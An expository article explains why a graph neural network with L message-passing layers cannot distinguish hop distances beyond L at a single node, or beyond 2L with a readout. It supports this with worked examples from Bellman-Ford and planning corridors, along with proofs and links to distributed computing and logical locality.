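# How the number of message-passing layers limits what graph neural networks can compute

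## Graph neural networks, layers and planning problems

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Chemists use GNNs to predict properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and researchers have applied them to social networks, combinatorial optimisation and automated planning. In the common design, called message passing, every node holds a list of numbers, and each layer recomputes that list from the node's own numbers and those of its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travels one edge per layer, so a network with a fixed number of layers can carry it only a fixed distance, whatever its weights or training data. This limit matters most when people train a network on small graphs and then run it on much larger ones, which is normal practice in learning to plan.

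Distance here means hop distance, the smallest number of edges on a path between two nodes. In the path a–b–c–d–e, the hop distance from node a to node e is 4. The L-hop neighbourhood of a node is the part of the graph within L edges of it, so the 2-hop neighbourhood of node a consists of a, b and c.

### One layer, then two by hand

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote at least eight earlier networks for graphs in a single form, which later work has kept with small changes. Let hᵢ(v) stand for the vector (the list of numbers) at node v after i layers. The starting vector h₀(v) holds whatever the input says about v. One layer then computes, for every node at once,

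mᵢ₊₁(v) = AGG { M(hᵢ(v), hᵢ(w), e(v,w)) : w is a neighbour of v }

hᵢ₊₁(v) = U(hᵢ(v), mᵢ₊₁(v))

The message function M computes a message from the vectors at the two ends of an edge and any data e(v,w) attached to the edge. The aggregation AGG pools the messages arriving at v into one vector. The update function U combines this pooled vector with v's current vector. M and U are usually small neural networks with weights learned in training. AGG is a fixed operation, such as a sum, maximum or minimum, applied separately to each position in the vector. It must accept any number of neighbours and give the same result regardless of their order.

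The depth L of a network is the number of layers, or rounds, that it runs, and its width is the number of values in each node's vector. For example, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) used a depth of 30 and a width of 64 in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, and kept both fixed between training and testing. Fixing the depth is a design choice. Gilmer and colleagues cite an older scheme, from 2009, that instead repeats the message exchange until it converges.

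After the last layer, the network can compute the answer to a question about one node from that node's final vector. For a question about the whole graph, a step called the readout combines the final vectors of all nodes into one output, often by adding them and passing the sum through another small network.

Suppose node a of the five-node path is marked. The width is 1, and the starting value is 1 at a and 0 at every other node. Each message is the neighbour's value, the aggregation is the maximum, and the update keeps the larger of the old value and the pooled message.

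| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After two layers, the mark at a has affected the value at c, but the values at d and e are the same as they would be without it. A third layer would extend its effect to d, and a fourth to e.

Using a different aggregation changes the numbers but not how far information travels. If each node adds its neighbours' values to its own, the row after layer 2 is 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, with the zeros in the same places. Greater width does not get information to d and e either, because it lets each node hold more values, but they all still move one edge per layer. The same is true for any other choice of M and U, since both functions use only information from a node and its neighbours.

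### The Bellman-Ford algorithm

One classical algorithm already works in this way. Bellman-Ford dates from the 1950s and finds the length of the shortest path from a chosen source node to every other node, in a graph where each edge has a weight such as a length or a travel time. It starts with an estimate of 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else. Each step then replaces every node's estimate:

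dₖ(v) = min( dₖ₋₁(v), the smallest value of dₖ₋₁(u) + w(u,v) over all neighbours u of v )

Here w(u,v) is the weight of the edge between u and v. At each step, a node computes the length of the path through each neighbour and keeps the shortest length found so far. After k steps, dₖ(v) is the length of the shortest path from the source to v among paths with at most k edges.

One step of the Bellman-Ford algorithm matches the formula for a layer exactly. The message is the neighbour's estimate plus the edge weight, the aggregation is the minimum, and the update keeps the smaller of that minimum and the node's current estimate. A width of 1 is enough. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs only two practical adjustments. It counts each node as its own neighbour, joined by an edge of weight zero, and it replaces infinity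 with a number larger than the sum of all edge weights. A network with maximum aggregation can do the same computation with the signs reversed, because the minimum of some numbers is the negative of the maximum of their negatives. *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2020) builds a layer on that identity.

A small example has four nodes, with p as the source. The edges are p–q with weight 2, p–r with weight 7, q–r with weight 3 and r–t with weight 1.

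| | p | q | r | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After step 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | ∞ |
| After step 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

In step 2, the estimate at r falls from 7 to 5 because the route through q has total weight 2 + 3. In the same step, t gets its first finite estimate, 7 + 1 = 8, which uses r's old value. The estimate at t reaches the correct value, 6, in step 3. The number of steps the algorithm needs depends on the number of edges on the lowest-weight route. Here that route, p–q–r–t, has three edges, although the hop distance from p to t is 2. If every weight is 1, the lowest-weight route also has the fewest edges, so the algorithm computes hop distances. On the five-node path, with a as the source, two steps give 0, 1, 2, ∞, ∞.

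Bellman-Ford has become a standard test case for what GNNs can learn because its structure matches theirs. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, argue that a GNN has to learn only a single step of the algorithm, an addition followed by a minimum, whereas one large fully connected network would have to learn the entire loop. According to *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021), aggregating messages with a minimum also makes learning much easier than using a sum, because the message function then has to learn only a linear function.

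Bellman-Ford repeats its update step as often as the graph requires, up to n − 1 times for n nodes if no weight is negative. However, a GNN with L layers can apply the step only L times, even if training produces a perfect copy of it.

### Planning in a corridor

Classical planning is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal, when every action has a predictable effect. In one of the simplest cases, a corridor has five cells in a row, c1 to c5, and a robot in c1 has to get to c5.

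The cells are the objects of the problem. Facts, which planning researchers call atoms, describe properties of objects, such as robot-at(c1), or relations between them, such as connected(c1, c2). A state is the set of all facts that hold at a given moment. The goal is also a set of facts, here only robot-at(c5), and any state that contains it is a goal state. The only kind of action is move(x, y), which requires that robot-at(x) and connected(x, y) hold and replaces robot-at(x) with robot-at(y) in the state.

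A planning domain defines the kinds of facts and actions, which are the same for every corridor. A planning instance specifies how many cells there are, where the robot starts and where it has to go, so a corridor of five cells and one of five hundred are two instances of the same domain. The corridor resembles Spanner, a standard test domain in which an agent walks along a row of locations, picks up spanners on the way and tightens nuts at the far end.

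The optimal value V\*(s) of a state s is the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal from s. It is 4 with the robot in c1, 1 with the robot in c4, and 0 in a goal state. If V\* is known, the greedy policy solves the instance without search by always moving to the next state with the lowest value. For example, from c2 the robot can go to c1, where V\* is 4, or to c3, where it is 2, so the policy picks c3.

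In practice, a network computes V(s), an estimate of V\*(s). A common training method is to solve small instances optimally with an ordinary planner and fit the network to the values along those plans. The estimates need not be exact, but the greedy policy picks the better of two next states only if that state gets the lower value. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) state in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* that the policy solves every instance in the class if V is zero only at goal states and every move the policy makes leads to a lower value.

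The usual measure is coverage, the share of test instances that a policy solves, normally within some maximum number of actions. A stricter measure counts only the instances solved in the fewest possible actions. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, compared two forms of aggregation on 306 test instances from eleven kinds of task. Policies that used a smooth version of the maximum solved all 306, 300 of them optimally, while policies that used a sum solved 270, 242 of them optimally. The theory of what GNNs can express does not explain this gap, but the gap is consistent with the observation that maximum and minimum aggregation suit shortest-path problems.

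### From a state to a graph

A planning state is a set of facts, so it must be converted into a graph before a GNN can process it. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Müller, Oster and colleagues, 2026) defines a direct translation called the object graph. Every object becomes a node, and two objects get an edge if some fact of the state mentions both. The edge is labeled with the kind of fact. A fact about a single object becomes part of that node's starting vector. The network must also be given the goal, so each kind of fact gets a second version that means "this should hold at the end", and the goal facts are added to the state in that version.

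In the corridor example, the facts connected(c1, c2), connected(c2, c3) and so on link the cells into the five-node path from before. The fact robot-at(c1) marks the first node, and the goal version of robot-at(c5) puts a different mark on the last. V\* is the hop distance between the two marked nodes.

In other domains, the graph changes as the plan proceeds. In Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks into given towers, the fact on(x, y) creates an edge between block x and the block y directly beneath it, and moving x removes that edge. Goal facts also create edges, so two blocks that must end up one directly on the other are neighbours in the object graph even while they are in different towers.

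Many planning networks work directly on facts instead of building a graph. Ståhlberg and colleagues introduced a design in which each fact receives the vectors of the objects it mentions and returns one message to each of them. Every object then pools its messages and updates its vector. Two objects that share a fact still influence each other within a single layer, so hop distance in the object graph still measures how many layers information needs to travel between objects. Another translation that Müller and colleagues tested makes each fact a node and draws edges only between a fact and its objects. A path from one object to the next then has two edges, so the 30 layers they used in every case cover only 15 such steps.

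The same network can take problems with any number of objects. All nodes share one update function and either one message function or one for each kind of fact, and the domain fixes the kinds of facts. The aggregation takes any number of neighbours, and a readout that sums over nodes takes any number of nodes. A network trained on corridors of ten cells will therefore return a value for a corridor of any length, though not necessarily a good one.

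Researchers rely heavily on this freedom because computing optimal plans for training is feasible only on small instances. Müller and colleagues trained on Blocksworld instances with 2 to 16 objects and tested their policies on sizes up to 100. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition as a benchmark, which includes an instance with 488 blocks. The number of layers does not increase with instance size. In a corridor of 100 cells with the robot at one end and the goal at the other, V\* is 99, but a network with 30 layers can carry information about the robot and the goal only 30 cells from each end.

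## Why a node cannot tell distances greater than the number of layers

Suppose a network with L layers has to output, at some node v, the hop distance from v to a marked node. If the mark can be more than L edges away, no such network gives the right answer on every graph. The argument has three steps:

1. After L layers, the vector at v depends only on v's L-hop neighbourhood.
2. Some pairs of graphs have the same L-hop neighbourhood around v but different distances from v to the mark.
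3. The network therefore gives the same output at v in both graphs, and that output is wrong in at least one of them.

All of this concerns an output computed from one node's final vector. A readout can do somewhat more.

### Why only the L-hop neighbourhood counts

A node v in one graph and a node v′ in another have matching L-hop neighbourhoods if there is a one-to-one pairing of the nodes u within L edges of v with the nodes u′ within L edges of v′ such that v is paired with v′, paired nodes have the same starting vector, and two nodes share an edge exactly when their partners share an edge with the same data. The claim is that v and v′ then have the same vector after L layers.

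In the textbook *Distributed Algorithms 2020*, Hirvonen and Suomela (2023) prove the corresponding statement for networks of computers, and their proof carries over to GNNs. It uses induction on the number of layers to prove the stronger claim that, after t layers, hₜ(u) = hₜ(u′) for every node u within L − t edges of v.

At t = 0, before the first layer, the vectors are the starting vectors, which by assumption agree at every node within L edges of v.

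Suppose the statement holds after t − 1 layers, and take any node u within L − t edges of v. Each neighbour of u is at most one edge further from v than u is, so u and its neighbours all lie within L − (t − 1) edges of v, and their vectors agree with their partners'. The neighbours of u′ are exactly the partners of the neighbours of u, so u and u′ receive the same messages. The aggregation pools these messages into the same vector, and the update function returns the same result for both nodes. The statement therefore holds after t layers.

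Each layer shrinks the region of guaranteed agreement by one edge. After L layers the region contains only v, which is enough to prove the claim.

The proof only requires the message, aggregation and update functions to give equal outputs for equal inputs, but it depends on what the starting vectors contain. Hirvonen and Suomela also require paired nodes to have the same number of neighbours, even at the boundary of the neighbourhood, because each computer in their model knows its number of connections from the start. For a GNN, the proof needs this condition only if the design supplies each node's number of neighbours as an input.

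### An example with three layers

Suppose the network has L = 3 layers and the graph is a path of ten nodes, v0 to v9, with one node marked. The network has to output at v0 the hop distance to the marked node. The mark is on v4 in graph A and on v9 in graph B, and the two graphs are otherwise identical.

| | Nodes, counting from v0, whose vectors must agree in A and B |
|---|---|
| Start | v0, v1, v2, v3 |
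| After layer 1 | v0, v1, v2 |
| After layer 2 | v0, v1 |
| After layer 3 | v0 |
| After layer 4 | none |

After three layers, the output y at v0 is the same in both graphs, but the correct answer is 4 in A and 9 in B. The errors |y − 4| and |y − 9| add up to at least 5 for any y, so the larger one is at least 2.5. An output of 6.5 achieves this minimum, while an output of 4 is correct on A but wrong by 5 on B.

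The same calculation works for any two distances greater than L, and the larger of the two errors is at least half the difference between the distances. With the mark on either v4 or v1000, for example, the larger error is at least 498. This error has no upper bound if paths can be arbitrarily long.

In a corridor of 100 cells that are identical except for a mark on the first, a network with 30 layers cannot correctly compute every cell's distance from the mark. Every cell at a distance of 31 to 69 has the same 30-hop neighbourhood, a row of 61 unmarked cells with that cell in the middle. The network must therefore give all 39 of these cells the same output, which is wrong by at least 19 for at least one of them.

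*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) uses the shortest chain on which the argument works, L + 2 red nodes in a row. Recolouring the last node green puts a green node in the graph but doesn't change the output at the first node. The paper adds that even a number of layers that grows with the graph would not help when two nodes have no path between them, because changing the colour of one never affects the output at the other.

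### What remains possible

A network with L layers can tell the distances 0, 1, …, L apart by running L steps of the Bellman-Ford algorithm with every edge weight set to 1. If an estimate is still infinite after the last step, the distance is more than L. With three layers there are five possible answers: 0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than 3". Adding a fourth layer only separates distance 4 from the greater distances.

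A network with L layers cannot reliably distinguish between distances greater than L. On the ten-node path, if there is no mark within three steps of v0, a three-layer network cannot determine at v0 whether the mark is on v4 or v5, whether its distance is odd or even, or whether there is a mark at all. This does not matter for some tasks, where it is enough to know whether something is close by, but it does matter for counting the steps to a distant goal.

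### Width, training and identifiers

Making the node vectors wider does not help. Even if a node's vector could store a complete description of its L-hop neighbourhood, that description would be the same in graphs A and B.

Training does not help either, because it only selects the weights, and the proof holds for every choice of weights. If the training data includes both graphs, the conflict causes training error that no weights can remove. If A and B occur equally often and training minimises the squared error, the best output is 6.5, halfway between the two correct answers. *What Graph Neural Networks Cannot Learn* (Loukas, 2019) makes the general point that a limit on what a network can compute applies regardless of the learning algorithm.

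Giving each node of the path a unique identifier does not help v0 tell the two graphs apart. The identifiers can be the same in both graphs, with v0 numbered 0, v1 numbered 1, and so on. The mark is then on node 4 in one graph and node 9 in the other, and both are too far from v0 for the mark to affect it.

Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, studied networks that use identifiers to answer a yes-or-no question about a node, where the answer must not depend on which node gets which identifier. If the aggregation is a sum and the update functions can be any functions, these networks can answer exactly the "strongly local" questions. A question is strongly local if, for some fixed radius r, the node's r-hop neighbourhood determines the answer in every graph. For example, whether the mark is at most 5 edges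 away is a strongly local question, but whether there is a path to the mark is not.

Identifiers do let a network compute more within the neighbourhood. In both a triangle and a ring of six unmarked nodes, every node has two neighbours that look exactly like itself, so an anonymous network gives the same output in both, no matter how many layers it has. With identifiers, a network can detect that the neighbours of a node in the triangle are also neighbours of each other. But Soeteman and colleagues prove that a sum-aggregation network with continuous update functions, such as the usual small neural networks, cannot give a positive output at exactly the nodes that lie on a triangle if whether the output is positive must not depend on the numbering.

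Some planning networks use random numbers for a similar purpose. Ståhlberg and colleagues, in their comparison of maximum and sum aggregation, filled half of each object's starting vector with random values. The output at v0 then varies from run to run, but it has the same distribution in graphs A and B, so the average errors on the two graphs still add up to at least 5.

Starting vectors can get around the limit only if they already contain information about distant nodes. For example, if the position of the mark is computed beforehand and included in the input at v0, the neighbourhoods in A and B no longer match, so the proof does not apply.

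### The LOCAL model of distributed computing

Computer scientists knew this limit decades before GNNs became popular. In the LOCAL model, a graph represents a computer network, with a computer at each node and a communication link at each edge. All computers run the same algorithm, and each has a unique identifier. In each round, every computer sends a message to each neighbour, receives its neighbours' messages and updates its state. The model counts only rounds and doesn't limit message size or computation. Suomela's *SWAT 2020 keynote talk* (2020) gives a physical reason for counting only rounds. Fetching a single bit from another machine on a local network takes perhaps half a millisecond, long enough for an old desktop computer to do about a billion arithmetic operations.

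If messages can be any size, the best strategy is for every computer to send all the information it has in every round. After one round, each computer has information about its 1-hop neighbourhood, after two rounds its 2-hop neighbourhood, and so on. An algorithm that runs for T rounds is therefore equivalent to a function from T-hop neighbourhoods to outputs. *Locality in distributed graph algorithms* (Linial, 1992) used this model to prove lower bounds on the time needed to colour graphs.

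A GNN layer is one such round. Loukas proved that GNNs and LOCAL algorithms are equally powerful if nodes have identifiers and the message and update functions can compute anything a computer can. For every LOCAL algorithm there is a GNN with the same states after every layer, and the reverse also holds. The equivalence has a positive side as well. Once the number of layers reaches the graph's diameter, which is the largest hop distance between any two of its nodes, a network with unlimited width can compute any computable function of a connected graph. (Limits on the size of messages create further obstacles.)

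*Is a LOCAL algorithm computable?* (2026) examines whether the function from neighbourhoods to states must be computable, a point on which definitions of the model differ. The answer doesn't affect the result about distances, because the proof covers arbitrary functions.

Hirvonen and Suomela give the example of colouring the nodes of a path with two colours so that neighbours differ, which amounts to finding out whether a distance is odd or even. Suppose one path has six nodes with the identifiers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and another has seven with 1, 2, 3, 7, 4, 5, 6. After two rounds, node 1 has information only about nodes 1, 2 and 3 in both paths, and node 6 only about 4, 5 and 6. An algorithm that stops then must give node 1 the same colour in both paths, and likewise node 6. But the two ends need different colours in the path of six nodes and the same colour in the path of seven, so the algorithm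 fails on one of them. The same construction works at any length, so the number of rounds has to grow in proportion to the length of the path.

The task is far easier with three colours, because the number of rounds needed then grows so slowly with the length of the path that it is almost constant. A task is therefore hard when the correct output at a node depends on something far away, not simply when the graph is large.

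### The same limit in logic

Logic offers another way to describe what a fixed number of layers can compute. Ståhlberg and colleagues express distances with a family of formulas. Let T(x) mean that node x has some target property, such as being marked, and let E(x,y) mean that an edge leads from x to y. Then

P₀(x) = T(x)

Pₖ(x) = ∃y ( E(x,y) ∧ Pₖ₋₁(y) )

The symbol ∃y means "there is a node y such that", and ∧ means "and". So P₁(x) holds if x has a marked neighbour, P₂(x) holds if x has a neighbour with a marked neighbour, and in general Pₖ(x) holds if a walk of exactly k edges leads from x to a marked node. Written out in full, Pₖ has k quantifiers, each nested inside the one before. To express that the shortest path has length k, Ståhlberg and colleagues define

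SPₖ(x) = Pₖ(x) ∧ ¬Pₖ₋₁(x)

where ¬ means "not". This is correct for a tower of blocks, where the relation "directly above" leads in only one direction. It needs a repair where edges run both ways, as between the cells of a corridor. From a cell next to the mark, a walk can go to the mark, back and to the mark again, which takes three edges, while no walk of two edges ends there. SP₃ therefore holds at a distance of 1. The remedy is to exclude all shorter lengths, by replacing ¬Pₖ₋₁(x) with ¬(P₀(x) ∨ … ∨ Pₖ₋₁(x)), where ∨ means "or". The nesting still has depth k.

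Optimal values in planning can be built from these formulas. Suppose the goal in Blocksworld is to clear a block that has k others on top of it, and the gripper is empty. Each of the k blocks has to be picked up and all but the last put down, so V\* is 2k − 1. Ståhlberg and colleagues write V\* as a sum with one term for each possible k, each using its own formula SPₖ. The sum stops at a largest k, N, which they relate to the number of layers. To cover towers of every height, the sum would need infinitely many terms, with formulas nested to unlimited depth.

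The formulas Pₖ belong to graded modal logic, which consists of the formulas that one can build from node colours using "not", "and" and counting quantifiers of the form "x has at least N neighbours y such that …". In Pₖ, N is always 1. Each quantifier ranges only over the neighbours of a node. Barceló and colleagues studied yes-or-no properties of nodes that one can define in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". They proved that a GNN without a global readout can compute such a property correctly at every node of every graph if and only if graded modal logic can express it.

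To prove one direction of the theorem, Barceló and colleagues construct the network from the formula. Each position in a node's vector is 1 if a particular part of the formula is true at that node and 0 otherwise. The layers evaluate the formula from the inside out, and their number depends on how deeply the quantifiers are nested, not on the size of the graph. The other direction holds for any choice of aggregation and update functions. *Weak Models of Distributed Computing, with Connections to Modal Logic* (2012) had already matched graded modal logic with a type of distributed algorithm that works like an anonymous GNN and whose running time equals the nesting depth of the formula.

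The restriction to first-order properties is necessary because a GNN can compute some properties that graded modal logic cannot express. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a node having twice as many neighbours with one label as with another. A GNN can compute this property by comparing numbers of neighbours, but this ability does not let information travel further.

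Full first-order logic can express longer distances than its modal part with the same number of nested quantifiers, because its quantifiers can pick any node in the graph. A formula can therefore check a distance by repeated halving. Two nodes are at most 8 edges apart if some node is at most 4 edges from each of them, and so on down to single edges. This takes three nested quantifiers, while the modal formula P₈ needs eight. But first-order logic also has a limited range. Haim Gaifman proved in 1982 that every first-order formula is equivalent to a combination of two kinds of statement. The first kind describes the neighbourhood of the nodes in question up to a fixed radius. The second kind, in the version given in *Differential games, locality and model checking for FO logic of graphs* (2020), states that the graph contains a certain number of nodes that are far apart and whose neighbourhoods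 all have some property.

The radius depends on the formula, not the graph. *First-Order Model Checking on Monadically Dependent Graph Classes* (2026) uses a radius of 7 to the power q for formulas with at most q nested quantifiers, which is 343 edges for q = 3. So for any fixed n, a first-order formula can express that two nodes are at most n edges apart. But no first-order formula can express that some path, however long, connects them, as *First-Order Model Checking on Generalisations of Pushdown Graphs* (2012) notes. GNNs have a shorter range, only one edge per layer. A single node's vector also cannot determine facts about the whole graph, such as whether it contains a marked node.

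### Guessing distances from other clues

A network can still infer the distance to the mark without receiving a signal from it if that distance is correlated with something near v0. For example, in many graphs, nodes with many neighbours tend to be closer to everything else. Suppose that in all the training graphs v0 has an extra neighbour when the mark is 9 edges away and none when it is 4 edges away. A single layer is enough to count neighbours, so a network can output 9 or 4 accordingly and be correct on all such graphs.

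This is consistent with the proof, which applies only to graphs whose neighbourhoods match, because the extra neighbour makes them differ. However, the network relies on a pattern in the training graphs, so if v0 has the extra neighbour but the mark is 4 edges away, the output is still 9.

A network's average error can be low even when a node's L-hop neighbourhood gives no information about its distance from the mark. If the mark is 4 edges away in nine graphs out of ten and 9 edges away in the tenth, a network that always outputs 4 has an average error of 0.5. More generally, a network can at best produce one output for each possible L-hop neighbourhood. For squared error, the ideal output is the mean distance among all graphs with that neighbourhood, and the remaining error is the variance around that mean. A network's accuracy therefore depends on how closely neighbourhoods and distances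 are related in the graphs it is given, and in the middle of a uniform corridor they are unrelated.

A GNN can classify most nodes correctly even when it cannot compute the property on all graphs. Barceló and colleagues trained networks to identify red nodes in graphs that contain at least one blue node, which no GNN without a global readout can do on all graphs. The training set had 5,000 graphs, half of them without any blue node. On new graphs of similar size, seven-layer networks without a readout classified 89.2% of nodes correctly when the graphs were lines and 96.5% when they were random graphs. Networks with a single layer and a global readout reached 100% on both.

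The figure for lines is not very impressive, because only about 20% of nodes had the property, and answering "no" for every node would be right about 80% of the time. The higher figure for random graphs probably has more to do with distance than with better guessing. Barceló and colleagues found that accuracy improved when the graphs had more edges, and they suggest that this is because distances are shorter, so a blue node is more often within seven edges.

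Loukas states that lower bounds of this type concern the worst case. A problem counts as impossible for a network if the network fails on even one graph. Loukas left finding similar bounds on depth and width for less extreme cases as an open problem.

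## What combining the outputs of all nodes adds

A planning network computes V(s) with a readout over all objects. The proof for single nodes does not show what this readout can express, because two graphs that match around one node can differ elsewhere. In the ten-node path with three layers, moving the mark from v4 to v9 leaves the vector at v0 unchanged but changes the vector at v4. If v0 is also marked as the starting point, a readout can determine that the two marks are 4 edges apart in one graph and more than 6 apart in the other. In general, a readout doubles the reach from L to 2L, which is the limit for anonymous networks, whose nodes carry no unique identifiers.

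### Meeting in the middle

Suppose two nodes D edges apart are marked as the source and the target. A network of width 2 can run the Bellman-Ford algorithm from both at once. After L layers, every node has its distance to the source and its distance to the target, with infinity in place of any distance greater than L. Each node then adds its two values.

No sum can be smaller than D, because going from the source to the target through any node takes at least D edges. For each node on a shortest path, the true distances to the two ends add up to D. If D is at most 2L, some node on that path is within L edges of both ends, so the smallest sum in the graph is D. If D is greater than 2L, every sum is infinite.

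For example, take a path s–b–c–d–t with source s and target t, an extra node w attached to c, and three layers.

| | s | b | c | d | t | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to source | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ | 3 |
| Distance to target | ∞ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | ∞ | 4 | 4 | 4 | ∞ | 6 |

The smallest sum is 4, the correct distance, although neither s nor t has it.

A readout that takes a minimum returns this number directly. A readout that adds needs one more step. Each node converts its sum into 2L + 1 values, one for each possible distance from 0 to 2L, with a 1 in the matching position and 0 elsewhere. Adding these over all nodes gives totals T₀, T₁, …, T₂ₗ, where Tⱼ is the number of nodes whose sum is j. The distance is then

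D = Σⱼ max(0, 1 − (T₀ + … + Tⱼ)), for j from 0 to 2L

The term for j is 1 if no node has a sum of j or less, and 0 otherwise. In the example, T₄ is 3 and T₆ is 1, so the terms for j = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1 and the rest are 0. If all sums are infinite, the result is 2L + 1, which here means "more than 2L".

This works for one source and one target. If two packages and their two destinations have the same kinds of marks, the smallest sum is the distance between the closest package and destination, whether or not they belong together.

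### Two stated limits for one architecture

*Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, by Ståhlberg and colleagues, states that their architecture "can find shortest paths of length up to 2L". Their *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* says that the network can determine whether paths of length up to 2L exist, but cannot capture shortest paths longer than L between two objects. Their paper on policy gradients gives only the limit of L.

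The statements are compatible if they refer to different places in the network. L is the limit for a distance stored in one object's vector, and 2L is the limit for a distance that the readout computes.

In the first paper's Visitall example, a robot has to visit cells of a grid, and with a single target cell V\* is the distance from the robot to that cell. Ståhlberg and colleagues express a distance of k with the condition that the robot is at some cell x and SPₖ(x) holds. This formula computes the whole distance at the robot's cell and needs k nested quantifiers. Another formula could check for a cell z that is i steps from the robot and j steps from the target, with i + j = k. Its nesting is only as deep as the larger of i and j, plus one quantifier over all cells, which the readout supplies. If i and j are as equal as possible, L layers are enough for every k up to 2L. The remark that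 mentions only the existence of paths therefore understates what the readout adds, because it can also return their length.

The figure of 2L applies when the marks are in the starting vectors, as in the object graph. In the designs by Ståhlberg and colleagues, the starting vectors contain no facts, and the first layer only gives each object information about the facts that mention it. This shortens the reach by one edge on each side, so 30 layers reach 58 edges rather than 60.

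### Why no readout gets past 2L

To show that 2L is the limit, it is enough to find two graphs with different distances for which every anonymous network with L layers gives the same output. Both graphs consist of two separate pieces:

- Graph A has a path of 2L + 1 edges, with the source at one end and the target at the other, and a cycle of m + 1 unmarked nodes.
- Graph B has a path of 2L + 2 edges, marked in the same way, and a cycle of m unmarked nodes.

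Both graphs have 2L + 3 + m nodes. The number m must be at least 2L + 2, so that the L-hop neighbourhood of every node on a cycle is a path of 2L + 1 unmarked nodes with that node in the middle.

For L = 2 and m = 6, the paths have 5 and 6 edges and the cycles have 7 and 6 nodes. The 2-hop neighbourhoods fall into seven types.

| What the node's 2-hop neighbourhood contains | Nodes in A | Nodes in B |
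|---|---|---|
| The source, at the node itself | 1 | 1 |
| The source, 1 edge away | 1 | 1 |
| The source, 2 edges away | 1 | 1 |
| The target, 2 edges away | 1 | 1 |
| The target, 1 edge away | 1 | 1 |
| The target, at the node itself | 1 | 1 |
| No mark, only a row of five nodes | 7 | 7 |

In A, all seven nodes of the last type are on the cycle. B has a shorter cycle and a longer path, so six of these nodes are on the cycle and the seventh is the middle node of the path, 3 edges from each mark.

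The same count works for every L. On a path of 2L + 1 edges, L + 1 nodes are within L edges of the source and the other L + 1 are within L edges of the target. An extra edge adds one node that is too far from both. The nodes of A can therefore always be paired with the nodes of B so that each pair has matching L-hop neighbourhoods. By the proof for single nodes, paired nodes end up with the same vector. The readout receives the same collection of vectors from both graphs and ignores their order, so it returns the same output for both, even though the correct distances are 2L + 1 and 2L + 2.

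One more layer would separate these two graphs, but moving more nodes from the cycle to the path can make the gap arbitrarily large. A 30-layer network gives the same output for a path of 61 edges beside a cycle of 162 nodes as for a path of 161 edges beside a cycle of 62 nodes, so its output is wrong by at least 50 on one of them.

The cycle only keeps the number of nodes equal, and a single corridor can do the same. Suppose a corridor has 125 cells, the goal is in the last one, the robot is in cell 63, and the network has 30 layers. The robot can move to cell 62, where V\* is 63, or to cell 64, where V\* is 61. After either move, the robot is at least 61 edges from each end of the corridor, so no cell is within 30 edges of both the robot and an end. Every type of neighbourhood therefore occurs equally often in the two states, so V is the same for both and the greedy policy has no basis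 for choosing between forward and back.

The policy network in the policy-gradient paper has a different readout. For each possible move, Ståhlberg and colleagues combine every object's vector before the move with its vector after the move, then add up the results. This does not help in the corridor if the facts connect neighbouring cells in both directions. Among the cells within reach, the two moves are then mirror images, so the policy gives them equal probability.

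### Hanf locality

Logicians call the general principle behind this proof Hanf locality. In *Hanf Locality and Invariant Elementary Definability*, Lindell, Towsner and Weinstein (2025) call two finite graphs Hanf r-equivalent if every type of r-hop neighbourhood occurs equally often in both. An anonymous network with L layers and a readout gives the same output on any two Hanf L-equivalent graphs.

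Hanf's theorem, from 1965, states that two graphs satisfy the same first-order sentences if they are equivalent at every radius and each of their nodes has finitely many neighbours. The graphs themselves may be infinite. The theorem is not useful for finite graphs, because two finite graphs that are equivalent at every radius have exactly the same structure. Fagin, Stockmeyer and Vardi proved a version for finite graphs in 1995. For every first-order sentence there is a radius r, which depends only on how deeply the sentence's quantifiers are nested, such that any two Hanf r-equivalent graphs either both satisfy the sentence or both do not.

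They also proved that if no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours, the counts need to agree only up to some threshold. For example, a sentence might not distinguish 50 unmarked nodes from 51. A readout that adds can, which is why graphs A and B need exactly equal counts.

*Local-Order-Invariant Logic on Classes of Bounded Degree* (2025) notes that locality results tend to fail for logics that are powerful enough. One example is first-order logic with a transitive closure operator, which can express that a path connects two nodes, however long the path is.

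### A readout in every layer

So far the readout has come only at the end, but many designs apply it in every layer, so that each node's update also uses a summary of all the vectors in the graph. A common way to do this is to add a virtual node with an edge to every other node. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) treats readouts in every layer and virtual nodes as equivalent.

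With a virtual node, any two nodes are at most two hops apart. From the second layer on, every node can receive information from anywhere in the graph, so the proof for single nodes no longer applies to the enlarged graph. But A and B still produce the same output, because the summary can record how many nodes have each vector but not which of them are close to each other.

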